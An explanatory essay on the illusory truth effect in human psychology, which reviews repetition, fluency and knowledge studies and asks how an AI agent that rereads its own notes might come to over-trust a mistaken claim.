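# The illusory truth effect and an AI agent that rereads its own notes

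## What repetition does to belief, and how an agent comes to reread itself

An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task in steps, inside software that lets it use tools and save files. For example, an agent might handle purchasing for a small shop. On Monday, after reading an email, it writes in its notes file that "the supplier's limit is 100 orders a day". That evening the software clears the text the model was working from. On Tuesday the agent starts with its instructions and the notes file, reads the line and plans around it. It does the same every working day, so in a year it reads its own sentence about 250 times. Perhaps it misread the email, and the limit applied to only one product. Nothing in this routine would reveal the mistake.

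People rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The effect is called illusory because repetition alone supplies "no new, probative information", as Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) put it in *The Trajectory of Truth*. Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1977 with trivia statements repeated over several sessions, in a study that *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes as a landmark. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment as having two phases. Participants first go through a set of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they judge the truth of a second set that mixes old and new statements, and the effect is the difference between their ratings of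 the old statements and the new ones.

An agent with a notes file seems to always be in the second phase of that experiment. Does its confidence in the supplier's limit rise with repeated readings, as a person's might? If so, how does that happen, given that the agent remembers none of the earlier readings?

An agent ought to believe its own notes to some degree, so the error to look for is confidence that rises on rereading without new evidence. Suppose the agent would give even odds on the 100-order limit without the note, and that a note like this one is nine times as likely to exist if the limit is real as if it is not. Reading the note once should move the agent to odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Reading it again should leave the agent at 90%, because the line was bound to be there the second time whether or not the limit is real. A phone call to the supplier confirming the limit, if equally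 reliable and independent of the email, would justify odds of 81 to 1, close to 99%.

### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After "John took his hat and", GPT-3 gave a probability of 31% to "left", 19% to "went" and 13% to "coat". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

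Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (about 200 billion in GPT-3) that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the shop's agent runs on the same weights in December as in January unless someone trains the model further or replaces it with a newer one.

The probabilities also depend on the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. *Context windows*, a page in the developer documentation of the AI company Anthropic, likens it to a "working memory", as distinct from the text the model trained on. The window holds instructions, messages, documents, the results of tool calls and whatever the model itself has just written. Windows have grown from 4,000 tokens in the GPT-3 version that Griffin and colleagues used to a million in Anthropic's larger current models. Whatever the window's size, text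 outside it has no effect on the next token unless it changed the weights.

So an agent's own past can reach it only as text that something puts back into the window. This text can be a note that the agent saved earlier and the software shows again in later windows. It can also be a summary. When a conversation is about to outgrow the window, Anthropic's software can replace the older part with a summary. The summary may well include a claim but leave out the exchange that led to it, and the supplier's email could easily be lost this way.

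### A file that loads whole, and a store that the agent searches

The shop is invented, but its setup is common. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context window and writes notes for itself as it works. An index file called MEMORY.md loads at the start of every conversation, up to its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. Longer notes go into separate topic files, which the agent opens only when it needs them. The files stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. If the supplier's limit is in the index, the agent reads it in every session, including those unrelated to orders, rather than only when it opens the relevant topic file.

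In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran agents of this kind for thirty hours on a simulated island. They reset the context every hour, so only the agents' files carried their experience from one hour to the next. The agents seldom deleted their notes. One had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be put down where it wanted it, but when it later tried from a greater height, the rock stayed in place. Another had falsely noted that throwing blocks was a more reliable way to stack them than placing them. These mistaken notes are similar to the 100-order limit. Nobody planted them, and the agents wrote them in good faith.

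Other agents keep too much material to load at once, so they store their notes as separate records. For each question, a search step loads a few of these records into the context window. The agent built for *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works this way and loads eight records per question.

The difference matters for repetition. A file that loads whole shows each line exactly as often as it stands in the file, which for the supplier's limit is once per window. With a store, the number of times a claim appears depends on the draw. Three of today's eight records might mention the limit, and six of tomorrow's. Corrections are also easier to miss. If 40 records concern this supplier and only one of them gives the right limit, a random draw of eight leaves that one out four times in five. A file that loads whole would at least have put the correction on the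 same page as the mistake. (Real search steps usually rank records by how well they match the question, so the draw is seldom random in this way, but the right record can still lose out.)

### Four ways to measure how sure a model is

Whether confidence rises depends on what one takes confidence to be, and researchers use several measures that go by that name.

The truth rating comes straight from the psychology experiments. Griffin and colleagues asked both people and GPT-3 to rate statements such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" from 1, "definitely false", to 6, "definitely true". If the shop's agent gives the supplier's limit a 5, its truth rating for that limit is 5. Of the four measures, this one allows the most direct comparison with the human experiments.

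Verbalized confidence is the probability or grade that a model states when asked how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example "I am 80% sure". The scale can also consist of phrases. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each of which stands for a tenth of the range between 0 and 1. The prompt also repeats the question and the model's earlier answer, so the model rereads its own claim when it reports its confidence.

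Sequence likelihood requires no question about confidence at all. The researcher takes the answer and looks up the probability that the model assigned to each of its tokens. In the version that Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, uses, the score for an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

If the agent's answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the score is the cube root of that, about 0.71. Without this averaging, long answers would score low just because they are long. The score depends on the exact wording, so "100 a day" and "one hundred daily" can score differently even though they make the same claim.

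To measure P(True), Tran follows an earlier method by Kadavath and colleagues, showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. Suppose the shop's agent sees "100 orders a day" as the proposed answer and assigns 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, with the remainder on other tokens. P(True) is then 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. Unlike verbalized confidence, this measure doesn't require the model to state a number.

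Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compare three of these measures in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Asked for the electrode at which oxidation occurs, a model from the Qwen family correctly answered "the anode", with a sequence likelihood of 0.96, a P(True) of 1.00 and a stated confidence of 0.95. When the researchers worded the instruction differently and the model gave the same answer, P(True) could drop to 0.00 while stated confidence stayed at 0.95. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that whether stated confidence or token probabilities look better can depend on how they are compared, so the choice between them is unsettled. A claim that a model "became more confident" after repetition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure rose.

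Some experiments record only the model's answers, not its confidence. For an agent, the answers may be the most important measure. The shop's agent, for example, caps the day's orders at 100 whether it is 60% or 99% sure.

### Three ways of meeting the same claim again

"Repetition" refers to three different situations for a language model, and applying evidence about one to the others requires further argument.

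A claim can appear several times within one context window. The shop's agent might open the supplier's email, a colleague's summary of that email and a chat message quoting the summary. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) recreates this with simulated social media feeds, asking a model to rate statements that it saw repeatedly in the feed and statements that it never saw. The model also rates importance, sentiment and interest, which helps to separate an illusory truth effect from a mere exposure effect, a general rise in ratings such as liking or importance after repetition. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gives a model the role of judge and shows it one or more news reports of the same claim, in some versions with a note that all the reports reprint a single wire story. In both designs the model can reread every copy word for word when it answers, whereas people in the human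 experiment have only a memory of the first encounter.

Rereading an unchanged note in many separate windows has no cumulative effect on the model, though this case appears to involve the most repetition, at 250 readings in a year. Each window contains the line once, and neither the window nor the weights keep any trace of earlier readings, so the model reads the line on the last day exactly as it did on the first. This is why Griffin and colleagues dropped a design for their GPT-3 experiment that would have put the exposure and the test in separate prompts. The agent may still trust the line far too much, but it would do so from the first reading. An experimenter would therefore look for the excess trust by varying the note, such as its wording or whether it names a source, rather than the number of readings.

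In the third situation, the agent keeps adding to its own notes. On Thursday it has 130 orders to place, holds 30 of them back, and writes, "Moved 30 orders to Friday because of the supplier's 100-a-day limit". The file now mentions the limit twice. A month later it might mention it a dozen times, each in different words, all based on one misread email. The agent then sees repetition that built up over days within a single context window. If it reads the file with no memory of writing it, it could take the entries for a dozen separate confirmations of the limit.

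Chen and colleagues build a simple version of this loop. Their store starts with ten records about an invented company, Baldrix Holdings, and some of the records give a figure that is wrong by one digit. At each step, the program draws eight records at random, the model answers a plain question about the figure, and the program adds the answer to the store as a new record. The prompt doesn't give the true figure or warn of errors. This repeats 150 times, so the agent's own answers soon make up most of the store. The program never removes records, so a wrong answer from the third step can still be drawn at the last.

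## The 1977 experiment and the explanation by ease of processing

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reported the first experiment on the illusory truth effect. College students rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. They rated a second list of 60 two weeks later and a third two weeks after that. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, while the other forty on each list appeared only once.

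The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and other fields. All were plausible, but few students were likely to know whether they were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on repeated opinions, gives two examples. The statement that a Malaysian man jailed for drunkenness takes his wife to jail with him counted as true, and "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies" counted as false. Hardly anyone can check such statements against memory, so even a weak influence on the ratings could be detectable.

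The students rated each statement from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning greater confidence that it was true. Ratings of the repeated statements averaged 4.2 in the first session, 4.6 in the second and 4.7 in the third, while ratings of the new statements stayed level. Ratings rose for both true and false repeated statements.

Two simpler explanations don't fit this pattern. If the students had started giving higher ratings in general as the weeks went by, ratings of the new statements would have risen too. If they had looked up the answers between sessions, ratings would have risen for the true statements and fallen for the false ones. Hasher and colleagues concluded that people use the frequency of a plausible statement as a criterion for its truth. People don't seem to rely on it heavily, though. Ratings of the repeated statements rose by only half a point in total, mostly after one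 repetition, and 4.7 is still much closer to the middle of the scale than to the top.

### The size of the effect across studies

The rise from 4.2 to 4.6 comes from comparing the same statements at two points in time, whereas the usual measure compares old statements with new ones. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) kept these measures separate in *The truth about the truth*, a meta-analysis that pooled 51 early studies. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations for the same statements over time and about 0.5 for old statements compared with new ones.

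A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen rating of an old statement is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Ye and colleagues had far more data, from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025 with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.37, or about 60% on the same comparison, after a correction for unpublished nonsignificant results lowered their figure. Henderson and colleagues had found that 96% of studies on the illusory truth effect reported statistically significant results, so some nonsignificant ones probably went unpublished. Small studies give noisy estimates, so if mostly significant results are published, small studies will seem to find larger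 effects than big studies do. Ye and colleagues saw this pattern in their data and used it to estimate what a study with no sampling noise would find.

Ye and colleagues' first draft had no such correction. In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the paper, a statistical reviewer objects that the draft's figure is probably inflated and proposes the method they then adopted. The corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44, so there is little doubt that the effect exists.

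However, the average includes some very different results. The effect was 0.41 for ordinary statements like those used in 1977 but only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read headlines on social media more warily. It was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but this difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies.

What people did at the first encounter mattered more. The effect was 0.47 when participants had simply read or heard the statements and 0.42 when they had done some unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one was. It fell to 0.10 when they had already judged whether the statements were true. The students in Hasher and colleagues' experiment judged truth in every session and still showed the effect, probably because the sessions were two weeks apart. According to Ye and colleagues, the protection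 from an early judgment wears off after about two days.

### How ease could pass for truth

The most common explanation of the effect is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Suppose a student reads "Osorno is in Chile" on Monday, has no idea whether it is true, and forgets about it. The reading still leaves a trace in memory, so on Friday the student recognises the odd name a little sooner and reads the sentence with less effort. The student may notice that the sentence was easy to read, but not that Monday's reading was the reason. Without better evidence, the student takes the ease as a sign that the sentence is true and gives it a higher truth rating.

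The explanation by ease of processing requires the first reading to have a lasting effect on the reader, so it can't apply to an agent that rereads the same note in separate context windows.

The explanation combines two claims, that repetition makes a statement easier to process and that easier statements seem truer. If the second claim is right, anything else that makes a sentence easier to read should also make it seem truer, even without repetition. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this with colour. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements that placed a city in a country, half of them about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. To vary ease of reading without varying the number of exposures, they showed some statements in blue or red, which stood out well against the white screen, and the others in green, yellow or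 light blue, which took more effort to read.

The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often than chance. The difference was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of what Dechêne and colleagues found for repetition.

A psychologist among the reviewers in the *Peer Review File* thinks it goes too far to conclude from the small figure that ease of reading matters less than ease of understanding. To compare the two, an experimenter would need a change of colour and a repetition that make a sentence feel easier by the same amount, and the studies behind this conclusion didn't match them in this way. Showing a sentence in blue instead of yellow may simply make it feel easier by a smaller amount than repeating it does.

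A more serious problem is that the colour effect may not be real. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies with statements in high and low contrast. They also tested a refinement of the theory, that ease matters most when it is surprising, for example when a legible sentence follows several faint ones. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but it had no effect on their truth ratings, even when it changed suddenly. After pooling their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought. This weakens what had been the simplest demonstration that ease alone can make a statement seem true. The evidence for the effect of repetition is much stronger and isn't affected by these results.

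Attempts to retrain people provide further evidence. *Reversing the Truth Effect* starts from the idea that people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two have usually gone together in their experience. If so, people should be able to learn the opposite association. In one experiment, participants went through a learning phase in which the statements that were easier to process tended to be false. Afterwards, they were less inclined to believe easy statements, a reversal of the usual effect.

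In the last experiment, the training used colour contrast but the test used repetition. The reversal carried over, so people who had learned to distrust legible statements also distrusted statements they had seen before. This is hard to explain unless legibility and repetition produce a common signal. The result seems better evidence for the fluency account than the original colour experiment, since it links ease of processing directly to the effect of repetition.

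### Remembering, familiarity and links in memory

Reading a statement can make it easier to process later, and the reader may also remember having read it. *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors* describes a 1992 study of this by Begg, Anas and Farinacci. They used obscure statements, and told participants that some were true and others were false, but gave no information about the rest.

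Their account involves two processes, familiarity and recollection. Familiarity is a sense of having met the statement before, which arises automatically and makes any repeated statement seem truer. Recollection of where the statement came from, or what the experimenter said about it, takes some effort and can raise or lower the rating. The account therefore predicts that people should rate a statement labeled "false" as less true if they recall the label, but as more true if they have forgotten the label and still find the statement familiar.

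Familiarity is closely related to fluency, or ease of processing, which many psychologists regard as the source of the familiar feeling. But a sentence in clear blue type can be easy to read even if nothing about it seems familiar.

Recollection and ease usually operate together, so an average rating can't tell them apart. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, used a statistical model to separate them. A simplified version shows how this can work. Let $r$ be the probability that a person recalls the label and follows it, and let $f$ be the probability that a person who doesn't recall it answers "true". Then

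$$P(\text{"true"} \mid \text{labelled true}) = r + (1-r)f$$

$$P(\text{"true"} \mid \text{labelled false}) = (1-r)f.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $r$. Suppose that participants answer "true" for 72% of the statements labelled true, 42% of those labelled false and 50% of new ones. Then $r$ is 0.30, and $f$ is 0.42 divided by 0.70, or 0.60. When participants did not remember the label, they therefore answered "true" 60% of the time, ten points more than for new statements, which suggests that repetition increased belief. The raw figure for statements labelled false is only 42% because it also includes the cases where participants remembered the label and answered "false".

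The same caution applies to some of the figures in the meta-analysis. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 when the first encounter came with no indication of truth, and 0.70 when the statement was marked as true. When it was marked as false, the effect was −0.18, meaning that people rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. Information about the source, such as a rule that everything a female voice said was false, brought the effect down to −0.73, while a plain label reading "false" left it near zero. (Only five results concerned such labels, so the comparison is shaky.) The results for statements marked false show that recollection outweighed familiarity, not that familiarity had stopped working, and recollection can do this only while people still remember the marker. An agent's notes file has an advantage here, because an agent that rereads a claim also rereads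 any doubt written on the same line.

People may also reason about repetition instead of feeling its effects. They might suppose that a claim has some truth to it because they know it has come up before. Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach tested this in *Truth by repetition… without repetition* by comparing statements that participants had met before with statements that were merely described as repeated, which can't make a sentence easier to read. In two experiments with 468 participants, real repetition had the larger effect, but the description alone had some effect too. So part of the illusory truth effect requires only the belief that one has met the statement before. An agent could form this belief about a line in its notes file, since the line was obviously there before.

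*A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) presents the main rival to the fluency account. It proposes that people judge a statement by what its parts refer to in memory and how well those references fit together. Before reading "Osorno is in Chile", the student may have known a fair amount about Chile and nothing about Osorno. The first reading gives Osorno a place in memory and links it to Chile. At the second reading, the statement seems true because it agrees with that link. The student doesn't need to notice that the statement is easier to process. *Truth by Repetition* (Unkelbach, Koch and colleagues, 2019) uses this theory to relate the older explanations, based on frequency, recognition and familiarity, to one another.

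If the effect came from recognising the printed words more quickly, it should shrink when a statement is reworded. Ye and colleagues found no sign of this. The effect was 0.36 for exact repetitions and 0.63 for reworded ones, though only 16 results concerned rewording and the difference was not significant. The effect also extends to statements people never saw but could infer from ones they did. This fits the referential theory well, because an inferred statement draws on links that already exist. Defenders of the fluency account can reply that the meaning has become easier to grasp even if the words are new, and the rewording results can't rule that out.

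A sharper test uses statements that share their parts but connect them differently. After someone reads "Osorno is in Chile", the claim "Osorno is in Peru" contains a familiar name, so it should seem somewhat truer if familiarity alone matters. Under a version of the referential theory that Ye and colleagues discuss, it should seem no truer, because it doesn't match the remembered link between Osorno and Chile. The shop's agent would trust anything that mentions the supplier's limit under the first explanation, but only the figure in its notes under the second.

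The ink changes in the colour experiments, however, create no links between ideas, so if they raise truth ratings, the referential theory can't be the whole explanation. Aktepe and Heck's results weakened that argument. The retraining experiments are now a better reason to think fluency plays a part, because people could learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false, and links between Osorno and Chile don't obviously explain that. The two accounts are also compatible, as Ye and colleagues point out. Ideas with strong, consistent links are easier to process, so links may be part of what makes a repeated statement feel easy.

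### Is it a mistake to trust ease?

Several psychologists think it is sensible to infer truth from ease of processing, although the word "illusory" suggests that people who rate repeated statements higher are making an error. In the *Peer Review File*, the psychologist who raised the point about colour also objects to the idea that this inference is always a misattribution. Claims are easier to process when they are coherent, fit what one already knows and are shared by many people, and all of these are reasonable grounds for belief. Rom and Unkelbach (2017), in *A Referential Theory of the Truth Effect*, similarly argue that the process they describe should lead to valid beliefs.

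The size of the shift in 1977 gives a rough idea of how reliable the rule would have to be. If the seven-point scale is read as a scale of probability, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from about 53% to about 62%. For that rise to be justified, true claims would have to be about 1.4 times as likely as false ones to come up again. This could be true in ordinary life, because teachers, reference books and friends repeat more truths than falsehoods about where cities are, and people correct at least some of the mistakes they hear.

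In the experiment, though, the ratio was 1, because Hasher and colleagues chose which statements to repeat and repeated true and false ones alike. The students applied a rule from one environment in another where it didn't work. How far to blame them depends on what they knew. A student who had forgotten the first session could reasonably treat a vague sense of ease as a sign of wider agreement, but one who remembered seeing the sentence on the previous list had the information needed to discount it. The same reviewer says the trouble is that people are insensitive to where the ease comes from. When they do trace it to something irrelevant, rightly or wrongly, it loses its value as information. The shop's agent is like the student who remembers, since it can know that its software reloads the notes file whether or not the notes are right.

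The defence of ease as a guide to truth also assumes that true statements are easier to process than false ones. People do find statements they know to be true easier to read than statements they know to be false, but this advantage disappears when they don't know whether a statement is true. Ease of reading therefore appears to depend on what people already believe, and it may offer little help with obscure statements, where they need it most. The remaining argument is that people encounter true claims more often than false ones. That depends entirely on who is repeating the claims, since an advertiser, for example, repeats whatever sells.

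How people interpret repetition can also depend on the question they are asked. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach found in three experiments that repetition could make information seem more fake as well as more true. Their ecological explanation is that people interpret repetition according to what it usually goes with in their surroundings. If this is right, repetition is a fairly general signal that people most often, but not always, take as a mark of truth.

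People seem to start treating ease of processing as a sign of truth early in life. *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development* reports a study of 24 five-year-olds, 24 ten-year-olds and 32 adults. The researchers wanted to know whether people pick up the connection between repetition and truth without noticing, or work it out by reflecting on their own thinking, a skill that develops later in childhood. Five-year-olds should already show the effect only if people pick up the connection without noticing, and all three groups showed it. The groups were small, and since the youngest children already had the habit, the study can't show when they acquired it or whether they learned it at all. Adults could reverse the habit after training, which is stronger evidence that it is learned.

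Repetition affected participants in that study even when they knew better. In their review of the research, *The illusory truth effect*, Udry and Barber (2024) likewise report that repetition raises belief even in claims that contradict what people already know.

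## Statements people know to be false

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised people's truth ratings even for statements they knew to be false, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Psychologists had long assumed that knowledge protects people from the illusory truth effect. Dechêne and colleagues, for example, wrote in their meta-analysis that the statements "have to be ambiguous", since people would otherwise judge by what they know.

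Later experiments have mostly found the same, but psychologists still argue about the cause. People may fail to recall what they know when they judge a statement, or they may go by how easily it reads before they consult their memory.

### Finding out what people knew

The procedure in 2015 was the usual one, except that half of the statements in both phases concerned things that people tend to know.

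Fazio, Brashier and colleagues used two methods to decide which statements counted as known to be false. The first used norms, which record how an earlier group of people did on the same questions. A falsehood could count as known if 60% of that group had answered correctly. The second tested each participant after the experiment by showing them the true and false versions of a statement and asking them to pick the correct one. Some participants correctly picked the Cyclops as the one-eyed giant of Greek myth, but still gave "The Minotaur is the legendary one-eyed giant in Greek mythology" a higher truth rating if they had read it twice instead of once.

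Waiting until the end to check what people know is a problem, because the experiment may have changed what they know. Suppose 100 people know about the Cyclops, and 50 of them read the Minotaur sentence once and 50 read it twice. If the second reading confuses ten people so badly that they fail the check, the experimenter will count them as people who never knew. Only the 40 who resisted remain in the second group, so the comparison understates the effect. It could also overstate the effect, because reading the odd sentence twice might lead some people with shaky knowledge to work out the answer and pass a check they would otherwise have failed.

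Fazio (2020) avoided this by measuring knowledge before the experiment. Participants again rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones, even when the falsehoods contradicted what they already knew. Testing people first might remind them of the right answers, but that should make the effect harder to find.

In the study of five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults, the researchers sorted 48 nature facts, most of them from the quiz game Brain Quest, into preschool, elementary school and middle school levels (Vanderbilt University, 2020). The adults therefore judged some statements meant for preschoolers, and repetition still affected them. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* reports an experiment in which 668 people rated false trivia claims about commonly known facts. Repetition raised their ratings whether or not they had first read an instruction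 meant to motivate them, though a stronger incentive might have worked better.

Older people may be an exception. Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017, *Competing cues*) expected that a lifetime's general knowledge might offset the feeling that a statement is easy to process. After two experiments with statements that contradicted what participants knew, they concluded that older adults rely on their knowledge despite that feeling.

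The results look quite different when people know a statement is false because someone has told them so. In a master's thesis, *Clarifying the Illusory Truth Effect*, Koger (2026) showed 102 people trivia statements three times each. Half of the statements carried the label "true" or "false". A week later, the unlabelled statements showed the usual effect, but repetition had made the ones labelled "false" seem less true.

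This need not contradict the 2015 result. If the label came with the statement each time, participants who read the claim three times also read the label three times. The Minotaur sentence, by contrast, doesn't mention the Cyclops. The strongest reversal that Ye and colleagues found also came from explicit correction. When experimenters told participants only after a delay which statements were false, the effect was −1.12 standard deviations, though this estimate is based on seven results.

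If remembering the label protects people, those with poorer memory for where a statement came from should show a larger illusory truth effect. Koger predicted this but did not find it, and that result is harder to explain than Koger's others.

### Does knowledge come first, or ease?

To find out why knowledge had failed to protect people, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues compared two multinomial processing tree models. A model of this kind splits a judgment into steps and gives each step a probability. The predicted share of "true" answers is the sum over all the paths that end in "true". Both models here use the same three probabilities:

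- $K$, that a search of memory turns up the relevant knowledge
- $F$, that the statement feels easy to process and the person takes this as a sign of truth
- $G$, that a person with nothing else to go on guesses "true".

In the knowledge-first model, the person begins by searching memory. If the search succeeds, the person answers correctly and ease has no influence. If it fails, the person answers "true" when the statement feels easy and otherwise guesses. For a false statement this gives

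$$P(\text{"true"}) = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G].$$

In the fluency-first model, a person who finds the statement easy answers "true" at once. The person searches memory only if the feeling of ease is absent or the person discounts it, and guesses if the search fails. For a false statement,

$$P(\text{"true"}) = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G.$$

Some invented numbers show how far apart the predictions are. Let $K$ be 0.8 for things people know and 0 for things they don't, and let $G$ be 0.5. Repetition raises $F$ from 0.1 to 0.2. The models then predict these shares of "true" answers for new and repeated statements:

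| Statement | Knowledge first | Fluency first |
|---|---|---|
| Known falsehood | 11% new, 12% repeated | 19% new, 28% repeated |
| Unknown falsehood | 55% new, 60% repeated | 55% new, 60% repeated |
| Known truth | 91% new, 92% repeated | 91% new, 92% repeated |

Only statements people know to be false can distinguish the models. Whether people use knowledge or ease first makes no difference for unknown statements, because they have no knowledge to use, or for known truths, because knowledge and ease both lead them to answer "true". If knowledge comes first, repetition should hardly affect how often people call known falsehoods true. If ease comes first, repetition should increase "true" answers even more for known falsehoods than for unknown ones (by nine points rather than five in this example), because most of the people swayed by ease would otherwise have answered "false".

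In 2015 the fluency-first model fitted the data well and the knowledge-first model did not. This suggested that people who know a statement is false may answer without using that knowledge, a stronger conclusion than the ratings alone could support.

### The case for putting knowledge first

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Shechter and Klauer, 2025) argues that the knowledge-first model lost because of how its inventors had set it up. One fault was that $F$ and $G$ only ever appear together, as $F + (1-F)G$, so the data can't separate them. For example, an $F$ of 0.1 with a $G$ of 0.5 gives 0.55, and so does an $F$ of 0.25 with a $G$ of 0.4. Shechter and Klauer merged the two into a single number and added a term for the boost from repetition.

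The more important change concerned $K$. The 2015 model used the same value for truths and falsehoods, but recognising a falsehood is probably harder. The claim that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day matches what the reader remembers. A claim that they sleep at night is a poorer prompt for that memory, and the reader must also notice the mismatch. Shechter and Klauer therefore allowed $K$ to be lower for falsehoods. In the invented example, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.65 raises the knowledge-first prediction for a new known falsehood to 19%, the same as under the fluency-first model. The models would then differ mainly in the gain from repetition, which is about two points in the knowledge-first model and nine in the fluency-first model.

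With these changes, the two models did about equally well on seven existing data sets, including those from 2015, so the 2015 data can't be used to choose between them. The fluency-first model did better on the data from the study of children and adults, and the knowledge-first model did better on a data set from 2019.

Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments, with 324 participants in all, to decide between the knowledge-first and fluency-first models. In the first, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were and then judged 120 statements true or false. The statements included truths, plausible falsehoods and falsehoods that hardly anyone would accept. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for truths, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results. The fluency-first model failed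 even when Shechter and Klauer allowed implausible statements to be harder to process from the start and to gain less ease from repetition.

The second experiment kept the statements the same and varied how easily people could recall the relevant knowledge. Before judging a claim such as "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", 126 German students read either a helpful cue (helicopters need fuel while gliders don't) or an irrelevant one. The helpful cues made people much better at telling true statements from false ones. They did not reduce the effect of repetition, although the knowledge-first model implies that how easily people process a statement should matter less when more of them find the answer in memory.

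The models also fit less well than in the first experiment. On a measure where 0 is a perfect fit, the knowledge-first model scored 13 and the fluency-first model 47. The knowledge-first model was clearly better, but its misfit was still statistically significant. Both models predict that falsehoods should gain more than truths, but in this experiment truths gained 0.50 standard deviations and falsehoods gained 0.14, which was not distinguishable from zero. Shechter and Klauer suggest that the fluency-first model did worse because it makes a more extreme version of this wrong prediction. The first experiment is better evidence for their view.

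They explain the 2015 result by arguing that people didn't know the "known" falsehoods well enough. As many as 40% of the earlier group may not have answered a given question correctly. The individual check may also have overstated knowledge, because it showed people the right answer. Someone choosing between "Cyclops" and "Minotaur" only has to recognise the right name, but someone rating the Minotaur sentence on its own has to think of the Cyclops unprompted. A person could therefore pass the check even if they had relied on how easy the sentence felt when they rated it earlier. This objection applies less clearly to Fazio's later experiment, though people who know something before an experiment may still not think of it during the experiment.

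Under either model, the 2015 title is right in the sense that having the correct answer in memory doesn't fully protect a person. The dispute is over whether recalling that answer does.

### When the scale hides the effect

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that repetition did not affect belief in claims as absurd as "The Earth is a perfect square". They concluded that the illusory truth effect does not extend to extremely implausible claims. In 2019, Pennycook, Rand and Fazio proposed that repetition might raise belief in absurd claims as much as in other claims, but without changing anyone's answer.

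Their simulation shows how this could happen. Each statement has a plausibility from −1 (absurd) to 2 (obvious). Across 100,000 simulated people, perceived plausibility varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each person answers "true" if theirs is above 0.5. Repetition raises everyone's perceived plausibility of every statement by the same amount.

Suppose that amount is 0.2, one of the three sizes they tried. When a statement with a plausibility of 0.5 is new, 50% of people call it true, and about 66% do when it is repeated. For a statement at −1, the share rises only from about 0.1% to 0.5%, because nearly everyone who moves up by 0.2 is still far below the cutoff. That rise is too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. The gain is also hard to detect for obviously true statements, because almost everyone already calls them true. Plotting the gain from repetition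 against the share of people who call a statement true therefore gives an arch that is highest in the middle, even though the internal shift is constant.

The peak falls at 50% if the shift is the same for every statement, and below 50% if implausible statements gain more. It falls above 50% if plausible statements gain more, or if the shift is largest for statements of middling plausibility.

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested which statements gain the most belief from repetition, using 503 people and 80 statements. They used ratings from earlier studies to choose eight statements for each tenth of the range from "nobody believes this" to "everybody does". For example, 61% to 70% of people had said it was true that Napoleon was born on Corsica. Participants rated how interesting half of the statements were, then judged whether each of the 80 was true. They called 52% of the repeated statements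 true and 48% of the new ones. The gain was largest for statements at 53% of the range (95% confidence interval about 49% to 59%) and shrank toward both ends.

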